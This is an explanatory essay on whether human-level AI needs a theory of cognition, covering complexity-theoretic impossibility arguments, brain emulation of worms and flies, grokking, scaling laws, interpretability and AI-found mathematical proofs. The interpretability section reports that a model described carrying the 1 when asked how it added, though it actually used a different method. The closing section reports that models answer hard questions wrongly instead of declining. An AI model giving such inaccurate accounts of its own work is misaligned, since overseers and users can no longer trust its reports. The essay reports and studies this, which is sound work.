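Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof does not establish its conclusion about human behaviour. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour. In their proof, however, D can be any "polytime-sampleable" distribution, meaning any that a fast program could generate samples from.

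The reduction has a problem in its first step, which uses arbitrary strings to represent situations. A method that is good at learning how people behave may learn nothing from those strings. If so, it can't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there is no contradiction. A human baby couldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance either, yet it grows up to behave like a human.

The proof does work if AI-by-Learning means learning from *every* distribution of this kind, and Guerzhoy finds that the appendix to the 2024 paper defines it that way. The theorem then shows only that no fast method can learn everything a fast program can generate, and computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s. It doesn't follow that human behaviour in particular is infeasible to learn, just as it doesn't follow from the NP-hardness of SAT that a particular instance of SAT is hard to solve.

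This also undermines the claim that Ingenia's task is easier than a real engineer's. Ingenia has better data than any real engineer but, unlike real engineers, needs a method that works for every distribution.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof has gone wrong by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in the proof refers to people, so "human behaviour" can be replaced with "labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs used in image recognition research. The same proof would then show that learning those labels is infeasible, yet a neural network learned them in 2012. Someone could argue that the network had managed an intractable task, so Guerzhoy adds an easy one, telling images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. A program can do this by averaging the pixel values.

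This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The nearest thing to one is a point Guerzhoy attributes to both the paper and van Rooij, that D isn't completely arbitrary because a polynomial-time program must be able to sample from it. Guerzhoy answers that this rules out far too little. Such a program can also generate the output of a cryptographic hash function, from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour is like this output.

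### Could someone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", and the theorem's very low bar is a poor basis for one. Suppose the situation is a half-written English sentence, the behaviour is the next word, and people could plausibly continue with any 500 of 50,000 words. A random guess succeeds 1% of the time. A program that always answers "the" succeeds at least 5% of the time, because roughly one English word in twenty is "the", so it clears the bar easily, though nobody would call it intelligent. Even if it did no better than chance at everything else, it would still beat chance overall, provided that writing made up a fixed share of the situations. So for actual human behaviour, the task that van Rooij and colleagues call intractable may be trivial. A stricter definition would avoid this result, but it would need a new proof.

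Someone might instead look for a part of human behaviour that is arbitrary. People can follow instructions, so perhaps they can carry out any algorithm, including ones that nobody could learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts this because human working memory is small. People need pen and paper for anything long, and if the data include what they write down, the steps may be much easier to learn. If the data leave the steps out, the task may become unfair. A machine couldn't predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret one-time pad (a random key used only once), but neither could another human. AGI requires human abilities, and a machine given the pad could encrypt messages as well as anyone.

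As Computational Complexity's *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) explains, a language model doesn't always give the same answer when it predicts the next piece of text. When it can't work out the exact answer, it can spread probability across several possible ones.

### Inductive bias

The other obstacle to a repair is inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. Without such a preference, like the one that helps a child pick out a third giraffe, a learner has no basis for generalising from examples. Suppose that three yes-or-no features describe an object, so there are eight kinds of object, and a learner has seen the correct labels for seven of them. If there are two possible labels and all labellings are equally likely, the eighth kind is equally likely to have either label, whatever the other seven were, so no learner can predict it better than any other.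 Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems.

In the real world, some labellings are more likely than others. If labels usually follow simple rules, such as "yes whenever the first feature is present", a learner that prefers simple rules will usually get the eighth label right.

The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a bias that suited photographs. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over an image. For each colour channel, a detector for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights to learn, while a unit connected to every pixel of a 100-by-100 image has 10,000. A detector that has learned to spot an edge in one corner can also spot it in the middle. This helps because the same shapes appear in different places, and it would help little if the pixels were shuffled.

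To prove that AGI by learning is infeasible, a theorist would have to show that no bias engineers could build into a learning system suits human behaviour well enough. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right biases, but points out that finding them hasn't been proved impossible. A theory of cognition might also help engineers find them. Convolutional networks, for example, descend from Fukushima's design, which he based on cells in the visual cortex.

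### Neither impossible nor inevitable

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) finds that a surprising number of arguments against language models come down to learnability, the claim that a suitable program exists but no feasible amount of data would lead to it. These arguments usually assume that P ≠ NP, and Guerzhoy thinks evolution poses a problem for that assumption. Physical processes on Earth produced people who use language. If producing such people is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP.

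Someone who believes that P ≠ NP can draw the less drastic conclusion that producing human minds was never one of the hard cases. This conclusion also fits Guerzhoy's own criticism of the Ingenia Theorem better. The unlikely event is also less absurd than it sounds, because of the observer selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom discuss. Evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so it is evidence against the broad claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable, but not a direct counterexample to the theorem.

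Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who makes this claim would have to prove that a tractable way to build AGI exists, and that they have it. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability. But proof is a very high standard for a forecast, since engineers rarely prove in advance that a new machine will work. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, it will be before anyone proves that one is possible.

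## Could a brain be copied without being understood?

Duplicating a brain was one of Allen and Greaves's three routes to the software, and it seems to need the least theory, because an engineer who copies a brain doesn't have to write a program for intelligence or find one by training. The simulated 6502 chip is a small example of how this could work. In principle, the people who simulated it could have copied it transistor by transistor without knowing what an instruction was, let alone how *Donkey Kong* worked. But they had to know how a transistor behaves, and they could easily test the copy by checking whether it ran the games.

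Whole brain emulation applies the same idea to a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" as Rapaport does, only for a copy that works in the same way as the original, down to some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style. But if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would contain the memory.

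### From a living brain to a running copy

Researchers have to record a brain's activity before they map its structure, because the mapping destroys the brain. The most common recording method makes neurons glow when calcium enters them, which happens when they fire. Researchers need to know how the glow relates to the firing, because the glow often changes too slowly to show single pulses. The most complete recordings so far capture about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain at once, and about half of a roundworm's neurons.

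To map the structure of a dead brain, researchers preserve it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. An anatomist has to recognise a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, but doesn't need to know what the circuit is for.

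Next, the researchers need equations for how each neuron turns its inputs into pulses and how each synapse changes with use. This step needs the most theory, and recordings often can't settle the details. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both send signals to a third:

input to third neuron = w_A × A + w_B × B

If A and B always fire together, the recording shows only the sum of their connection strengths, w_A and w_B. An experimenter has to silence one neuron to find out how strong each connection is.

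Finally, the researchers run the model, usually in a simulated body, and compare it with the animal. They have to decide beforehand what counts as a match, but Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed standard.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after a 15-year project in which they traced neurons through printed photographs with coloured pens. The diagram combines data from several worms and shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical connections, called gap junctions. Other teams have since mapped about ten more worms.

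Forty years later, no simulation can do everything the worm does. A real worm finds food by following chemicals, seeks out its preferred temperature, learns which smells come with food or harm, and sleeps. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that could crawl. But signals ran only from its neurons to its body, so it couldn't respond to anything it met. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, added signals from the body back to the neurons, and its worm can zigzag towards a chemical as real worms do. It models 136 neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, but its makers checked only five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real cells. They estimated the rest by grouping similar neurons.

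The wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues measured this directly for 23,433 pairs of neurons by switching on neurons with light and watching how others responded. The signals often differed from what would be expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. The worm's genes encode more than 300 such chemicals, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them. Up to half of the synaptic connections also vary between worms, even those of the same age and sex.

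Researchers can instead skip the biology and train a neural network to predict the recordings. Quilee Simeon and colleagues did this with data from 284 worms and could predict activity roughly 14 to 20 seconds ahead. Doubling the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. At that rate, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, and the model would still cover only the neurons' activity, without the senses or the body.

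The worm's history is evidence that a wiring diagram isn't most of the work of copying a brain, but it is weaker evidence that copying can't succeed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and researchers couldn't switch the worm's neurons on and off with light until 2005. The worm may also be unusually hard to copy for its size, because most of its neurons send graded signals instead of pulses and it relies heavily on chemicals that bypass the wiring.

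### The wiring of a fly

The first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain came out in October 2024. It was the work of the FlyWire consortium, and the essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* gives its size as 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, but people still spent 33 person-years correcting it, according to the neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

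Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of this map, with about 127,400 neurons, into a working model. They gave every neuron the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input from other neurons. Input fades over about 5 milliseconds (τ), and the voltage drifts back to rest over about 20 (T). Whenever a connected neuron fires, g jumps by

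0.275 mV × number of synapses between the two neurons

A pulse from another neuron makes the voltage jump up if that neuron is excitatory and down if it is inhibitory. Software had predicted each neuron's type from the microscope images. A neuron that reaches −45 mV fires and resets. One excitatory pulse arriving through 100 synapses raises the voltage by at most about 4.3 mV, short of the 7 mV needed to fire, but two such pulses arriving together are enough.

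Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275, and took everything else from the map or from earlier measurements. Their model leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides, hunger, learning and the shapes of neurons, and its neurons fire only when stimulated.

The model works surprisingly well. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached MN9, a neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 fired in only one of 100 versions, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring and not just on the network's size.

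The model also led to a discovery. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though too weakly to override a strong taste of sugar. Shiu and colleagues activated them in living flies and found the same two effects. Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a later connectome-based model that identified ten types of neuron that probably coordinate grooming. Activating one inhibitory type made real flies stop grooming almost at once. In both cases, researchers learned how a circuit works by building a rough copy of it.

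The model's mistakes show why the behaviour of individual neurons matters. A neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it doesn't in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom silences a second neuron, which normally holds back a third. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so Phantom can't release the third. A better map wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the model's assumption about how neurons behave at rest.

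### What 91% accuracy means

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions on real flies, and 91% were right. Most were answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether silencing it stops flies from extending the proboscis.

The largest group came from an experiment in which the researchers activated 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and ten of them produced it. It predicted no movement for the other 95 and was wrong about four. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. But only 14 types produced any movement, so someone who always answered "no" would have scored 87%. Shiu and colleagues also report an accuracy of 84% when this experiment is excluded.

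These are good results for a model with one adjustable number. They concern the circuits for feeding and antennal grooming, which are two of the best understood in the fly, and they don't measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces.

### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains, released a video of a simulated fly. It walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. A few days later, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). He credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy" and called it "a real uploaded animal", but acknowledged that it couldn't form long-term memories and that nobody had scanned the body. Gizmodo attributes to Eon a figure of 95% for how well the virtual neurons match those of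 a real fly. The 91% matches the score of Shiu and colleagues' model, which had no body.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company joined that brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. The program repeats a cycle every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Dust, for example, activates touch neurons in the antennae.
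2. The brain model works out which other neurons fire.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "go forward", "turn" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers, which have already learned to imitate real flies, move the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses.

A real fly has more than a thousand of these command neurons. Eon's engineers used only a few and chose by hand how strongly those should affect the body. The video also showed activity from a model of the fly's visual system, which the company described as "somewhat decorative" because it had little influence on behaviour.

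The critics' main objection was that the body model produced most of the visible behaviour. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the brain model and produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a controller trained to walk can turn even a badly timed signal into a normal step, which hides the brain model's errors. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, wants researchers to judge a copy by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, rather than by whether it reaches the food.

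For *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington attached a simulation of the roundworm's nervous system to a fly's body. They connected 148 sensors on the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. Then they trained an artificial network to convert the output of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs, rewarding it when the body moved like a real fly. The body walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The group says a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, because all the learning took place in the artificial network.

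The sphinx shows that realistic walking is no evidence of a realistic brain. Eon's brain model may still have contributed to the fly's behaviour, since it did choose between walking, grooming and feeding. A direct test would be to shuffle the connections in Eon's fly and see whether it still behaved normally, as Shiu and colleagues did for MN9. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley recommends this kind of control for the whole field. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon hadn't released the code joining brain to body, so outsiders couldn't run the test.

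The word "upload" also implies that a particular animal has moved into the computer, with whatever it had learned. Eon's fly has average neurons and estimated connection strengths, and it can't learn. Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels, but by that standard Shiu and colleagues had already partly uploaded a fly in 2024. Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". The critics were right to object to the word "upload". Eon itself says in its technical post that the demonstration doesn't prove structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

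In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a better map, a complete connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and was the largest brain map to date. Hobbyists soon connected it to video games such as *Doom*. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code was public and found that most didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement, and that some relied on so much extra training that the connectome hardly mattered. But because the new map includes the nerve cord, researchers can now try to replace ready-made walking controllers with the fly's own circuits.

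### Mice and people

Mapping a neuron has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron, in today's money, at about $16,500 for the original worm and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. The table uses the zebrafish figure for larger brains, which probably understates the cost for mammals because their neurons are bigger and harder to trace.

| | Neurons | Images at 10-nanometre resolution | Cost at $100 a neuron |
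|---|---|---|---|
| Male fruit fly | 166,000 | about 0.1 petabytes | $17 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 1,000 petabytes | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 2 to 2.8 million petabytes | $8.6 trillion |

The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. Projects under way in 2025 were aiming for ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a human brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In March 2026, the company Eon said it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Unless mapping speeds up enormously, Eon would have to guess most of the wiring.

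Brain mapping might speed up. Tracing neurons is mostly image analysis, and the latest AI methods make about a tenth as many of the important errors as earlier ones. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the coming progress. Computing power is a smaller obstacle than mapping. Simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single top-end AI chip can manage, and one or two terabytes of memory, which would require four to seven chips. Teams have already run simplified simulations at close to human scale, but with invented wiring, because nobody has a map of the real wiring.

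Recording neural activity is harder to speed up. Researchers can take their time photographing a dead brain, but a living one has to survive the measurement, and light doesn't travel far through brain tissue. The best recordings from mice capture about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. They propose instead to learn from worms, flies and fish how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour, then use that knowledge to fill in what nobody can measure in larger animals. Copying a larger brain will therefore depend more on a theory of how neurons work.

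The theory would have to be accurate, because small errors can build up. As a rough model, suppose that each pulse triggers an average of *m* further pulses. After 100 rounds, activity is multiplied by *m*¹⁰⁰. If *m* is exactly 1, activity stays level. If a slight error in synapse strength raises *m* to 1.05, activity grows about 130-fold, and at 0.95 it almost dies out. Real brains adjust themselves to prevent this, so a copy would need the same adjustments.

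Landgrebe and Smith would say that nobody can ever obtain a good enough model of a brain, but the fly work suggests that a crude model of a brain's parts can reproduce some of what the whole brain does. Nobody yet knows how much detail a copy of a human brain would need. It would be easier to test than a copy of a fly's, because it could talk. If a copy of a mathematician remembered the mathematician's childhood and could prove theorems, its makers wouldn't need a theory of thought to see that they had succeeded. If it had a seizure or stayed silent, they would have to work out which missing detail caused the failure.

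## What has machine learning achieved without a theory of cognition?

Engineers who train a machine don't have to copy a brain or write down how thinking works. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write a program that could converse convincingly, even if none of their work was wasted, so he looked for a quicker method. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", in which case the program would be easy to write.

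Turing expected an experimenter to try one design for the child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Evolution also works by trial and error, but an experimenter who finds a weakness can often think of a way to fix it. Turing also expected the machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The idea of building an intelligence without understanding it is therefore about as old as AI research.

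Richard Sutton, who helped develop the reward-learning rule that neuroscientists later recognised in dopamine cells, thinks the history of the field supports this approach. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that use more computation have beaten methods based on human knowledge "by a large margin". Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computing. A researcher who builds expert knowledge into a program gets a quick improvement. But if the price halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much computing after ten years, and a simpler program that can use it outperforms the one built on expert knowledge.

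Sutton's first example is chess. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. But grandmasters had helped tune how the machine judged positions, so it also drew on human knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better example, because it started in 2017 with only the rules and became stronger than the best existing chess program by playing against itself.

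The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that human ingenuity had just moved, for instance into designing convolutional networks. Brooks is right, but that design relies on knowledge about pictures, which a person can have without knowing how anyone thinks.

### What engineers specify and what training finds

A very small network shows the division of labour. Its task is modular addition, which is the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock 7 + 8 = 3, because the hand passes 12 and starts again. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied networks that learned to do this on a "clock" with 113 hours. The engineer specifies four things:

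1. The architecture, here a one-layer transformer, which is a miniature version of the networks behind chatbots.
2. The data. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network sees the answers to 30% of them.
3. The objective, which is to make the average of −ln p small, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer.
4. The update rule, which changes every adjustable number, or weight, a little at each step:

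new weight = old weight − η × (rate at which the error rises with that weight)

If the error rises by 2 for each unit increase in a weight and η is 0.01, the rule lowers that weight by 0.02. It also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. None of the four items describes a method of adding.

A network trained to do sums at first memorises its examples. After about 1,400 passes through the data, it gets those sums right but fails on others. Thousands of passes later, it quite suddenly starts to get almost all the unseen sums right too, a change researchers call grokking. It has found a general method that nobody programmed into it.

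Nanda and colleagues worked out the method afterwards. The network turns each number into an angle, as a clock face does, and adds the angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gives every possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* a score:

score of c = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over a few values of k

When *c* is correct, every cosine equals 1. With *k* = 1 alone, an answer off by one would score 0.998, which is too close to the correct answer's score. The main network in the study used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

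The researchers tested this account by removing particular frequencies from the network's activity and observing the effect on its answers. They also found that the trigonometric method had grown gradually before the sudden improvement, while the network still relied on memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that these act as noise that masks the general method, and that test results jump only when training removes the memorised answers.

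Even this network is not entirely easy to explain. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. Three years after Nanda and colleagues' work, researchers were still working out why training reliably arrives at angles from random starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains this as a kind of lottery in which those weights give some frequencies an advantage.

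So a machine can learn a method its makers didn't have in mind and may understand only later. But the engineers knew exactly what a correct answer was, and training depended on that.

Large language models come from the same four ingredients. The data are trillions of words of text, and the first objective is to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers then usually add a second stage, in which the model attempts problems and an automatic check rewards correct answers. The check might run the model's program to see if it works, or compare its answer with a known solution.

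### A formula for progress

Developers also found that they could predict how much a larger model would improve. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula to their errors:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Loss is again the average of −ln p, now for the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable text would be even for a perfect model, like the scatter in Shmueli's formula that no model can remove. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data.

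DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion pieces of text. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Most of the avoidable error comes from the shortage of data. The computation needed for training is roughly 6 × N × D, so for a similar price DeepMind could train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text. That model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion pieces of text:

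1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Despite this seemingly tiny difference, Chinchilla scored about 68% on a broad test of school and professional subjects, while Gopher scored 60%. Other developers soon began to train their models on much more text.

This was the kind of systematic improvement that Hsu had found hard to imagine without deeper comprehension. Like Flamsteed's tide tables, the formula describes a pattern in past records and contains no theory of language, let alone of thought. Another team got noticeably different constants when it refitted the published data in 2024, and better training methods change the constants too. The returns diminish steeply, since halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. And because the loss is an average over all text, the formula doesn't predict when a model will become able to write a proof.

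### How much can researchers explain afterwards?

Interpretability researchers study how trained models produce their outputs. They have a nearly complete explanation of how models do modular addition, but they can explain only some of the behaviour of large models.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the size of the sum, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as schoolchildren do. It had apparently learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but had learned a different way to add.

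The lessons from small networks sometimes carry over to language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a spiral and add them by something like the clock method. But Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Haiku, the model they studied, was small even by the standards of the time. In late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to partial methods that help with particular safety problems, a considerable retreat for some of the people who had explained modular addition.

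Users of the strongest systems don't understand them much better. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, asks a language model to propose changes to a program, scores the results and keeps the best for the next round, much as Bakewell bred from his best sheep. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and equalled it on 36. It did better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", and Gómez-Serrano said, "We don't know why."

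Researchers have explained how a network does modular addition, but nobody has a comparable explanation of how a late-2026 model finds a difficult proof. The lack of one hasn't stopped models from improving, but it matters a great deal for safety, because a developer who can't explain a model's behaviour has trouble ruling out bad behaviour in new situations.

### Two famous problems in mathematics

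Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of AlphaEvolve's results in a few months, but that can't be said of what came a year later.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all the important zeros of a certain function on a single line, which gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of this number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

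In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line, where the previous best result was at least 41.6%. In October AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

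The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles and that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several independent programs had also checked the logic, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

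*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who contributed what. Alpöge had a plan for combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. An older proof of a related result relies on counting some solutions several times, and there is no obvious way to do that with whole numbers. The ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of operations called theta lifts instead. Claude suggested using √X links to study the primes up to X, which Alpöge expected would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

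Nobody yet understands the whole proof, so mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but can't explain why in terms a person could follow. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's prediction that distilling the ideas will take years. People may manage it, since human experts had already unpacked the October result by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

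The second problem needed less human help. A linear operator is a rule that transforms vectors, and a subspace is invariant if the rule never moves anything out of it. When a globe spins, for instance, its axis is invariant. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (more than one), there is always an invariant line, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains. With infinitely many dimensions there may be no such line, but there may still be something larger. Take the rule that shifts an endless list of numbers one place to the right:

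(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) → (0, x₁, x₂, …)

Lists that begin with 0 still begin with 0 after the operator is applied, so together they form an invariant subspace. For decades mathematicians asked whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space, has one.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper that answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative. It presents an operator with no closed invariant subspaces except the trivial ones, the zero subspace and the whole space. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) records that an internal Claude model is credited with the result, while Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal version from scratch, and three separate proof checkers accepted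 it.

Neither result could have been in the training data, because neither was known. Roitblat suspected that the discoveries needed for AGI might have no partly working versions, so progress would be invisible until the end. In mathematics, at least, progress was visible. In about a year, AI went from small improvements on minor problems to partial results on the Riemann hypothesis, and then to a proof of it.

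### Beyond problems with a proof checker

Mathematics suits machine learning unusually well, because the rules never change and a computer can check the work. Landgrebe and Smith could accept all these proofs and still argue that human affairs are different. Forecasting is a better test of their position, because elections, wars and markets are the kind of system they think no model can handle, and nobody can train a model on the answers to questions about next month's news.

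The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems with professional human forecasters on the same questions. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which covers questions from May to August, the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is not statistically significant. In spring 2025 the professionals' lead was 20 points. Bots can read the latest news, so the result doesn't show that a model fitted to the past stays accurate indefinitely. The professionals read the news too, and the bots now use it about as well as they do.

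Human forecasters and AI models both do badly on some questions. Mowshowitz points out that a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035. When someone asked Claude for the probability of a proof within 40 days, it gave 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated.

Choosing what to investigate is even less like solving a problem with a known answer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same coding agent always carried them out, so programming skill made no difference. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 human experts. Overall, those attempts used 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5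 needed to get equally far.

This is direct evidence against the idea that machines can only carry out plans that people have made. But it covers only one field, where experiments are fast and produce a numerical result, conditions that historians and field biologists rarely have.

### What is still missing

The same models have surprising weaknesses. The firm Artificial Analysis tests them on difficult factual questions. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm measures the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 that share was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If it got 60 of 100 questions right, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline 16. The share was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and only 4% for one version of Google's Gemini 4.

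Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way people mark tests. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess can't lose. Suppose that a wrong answer costs *c* points instead. Then a guess with a probability *p* of being right is worthwhile only if

p > c / (1 + c)

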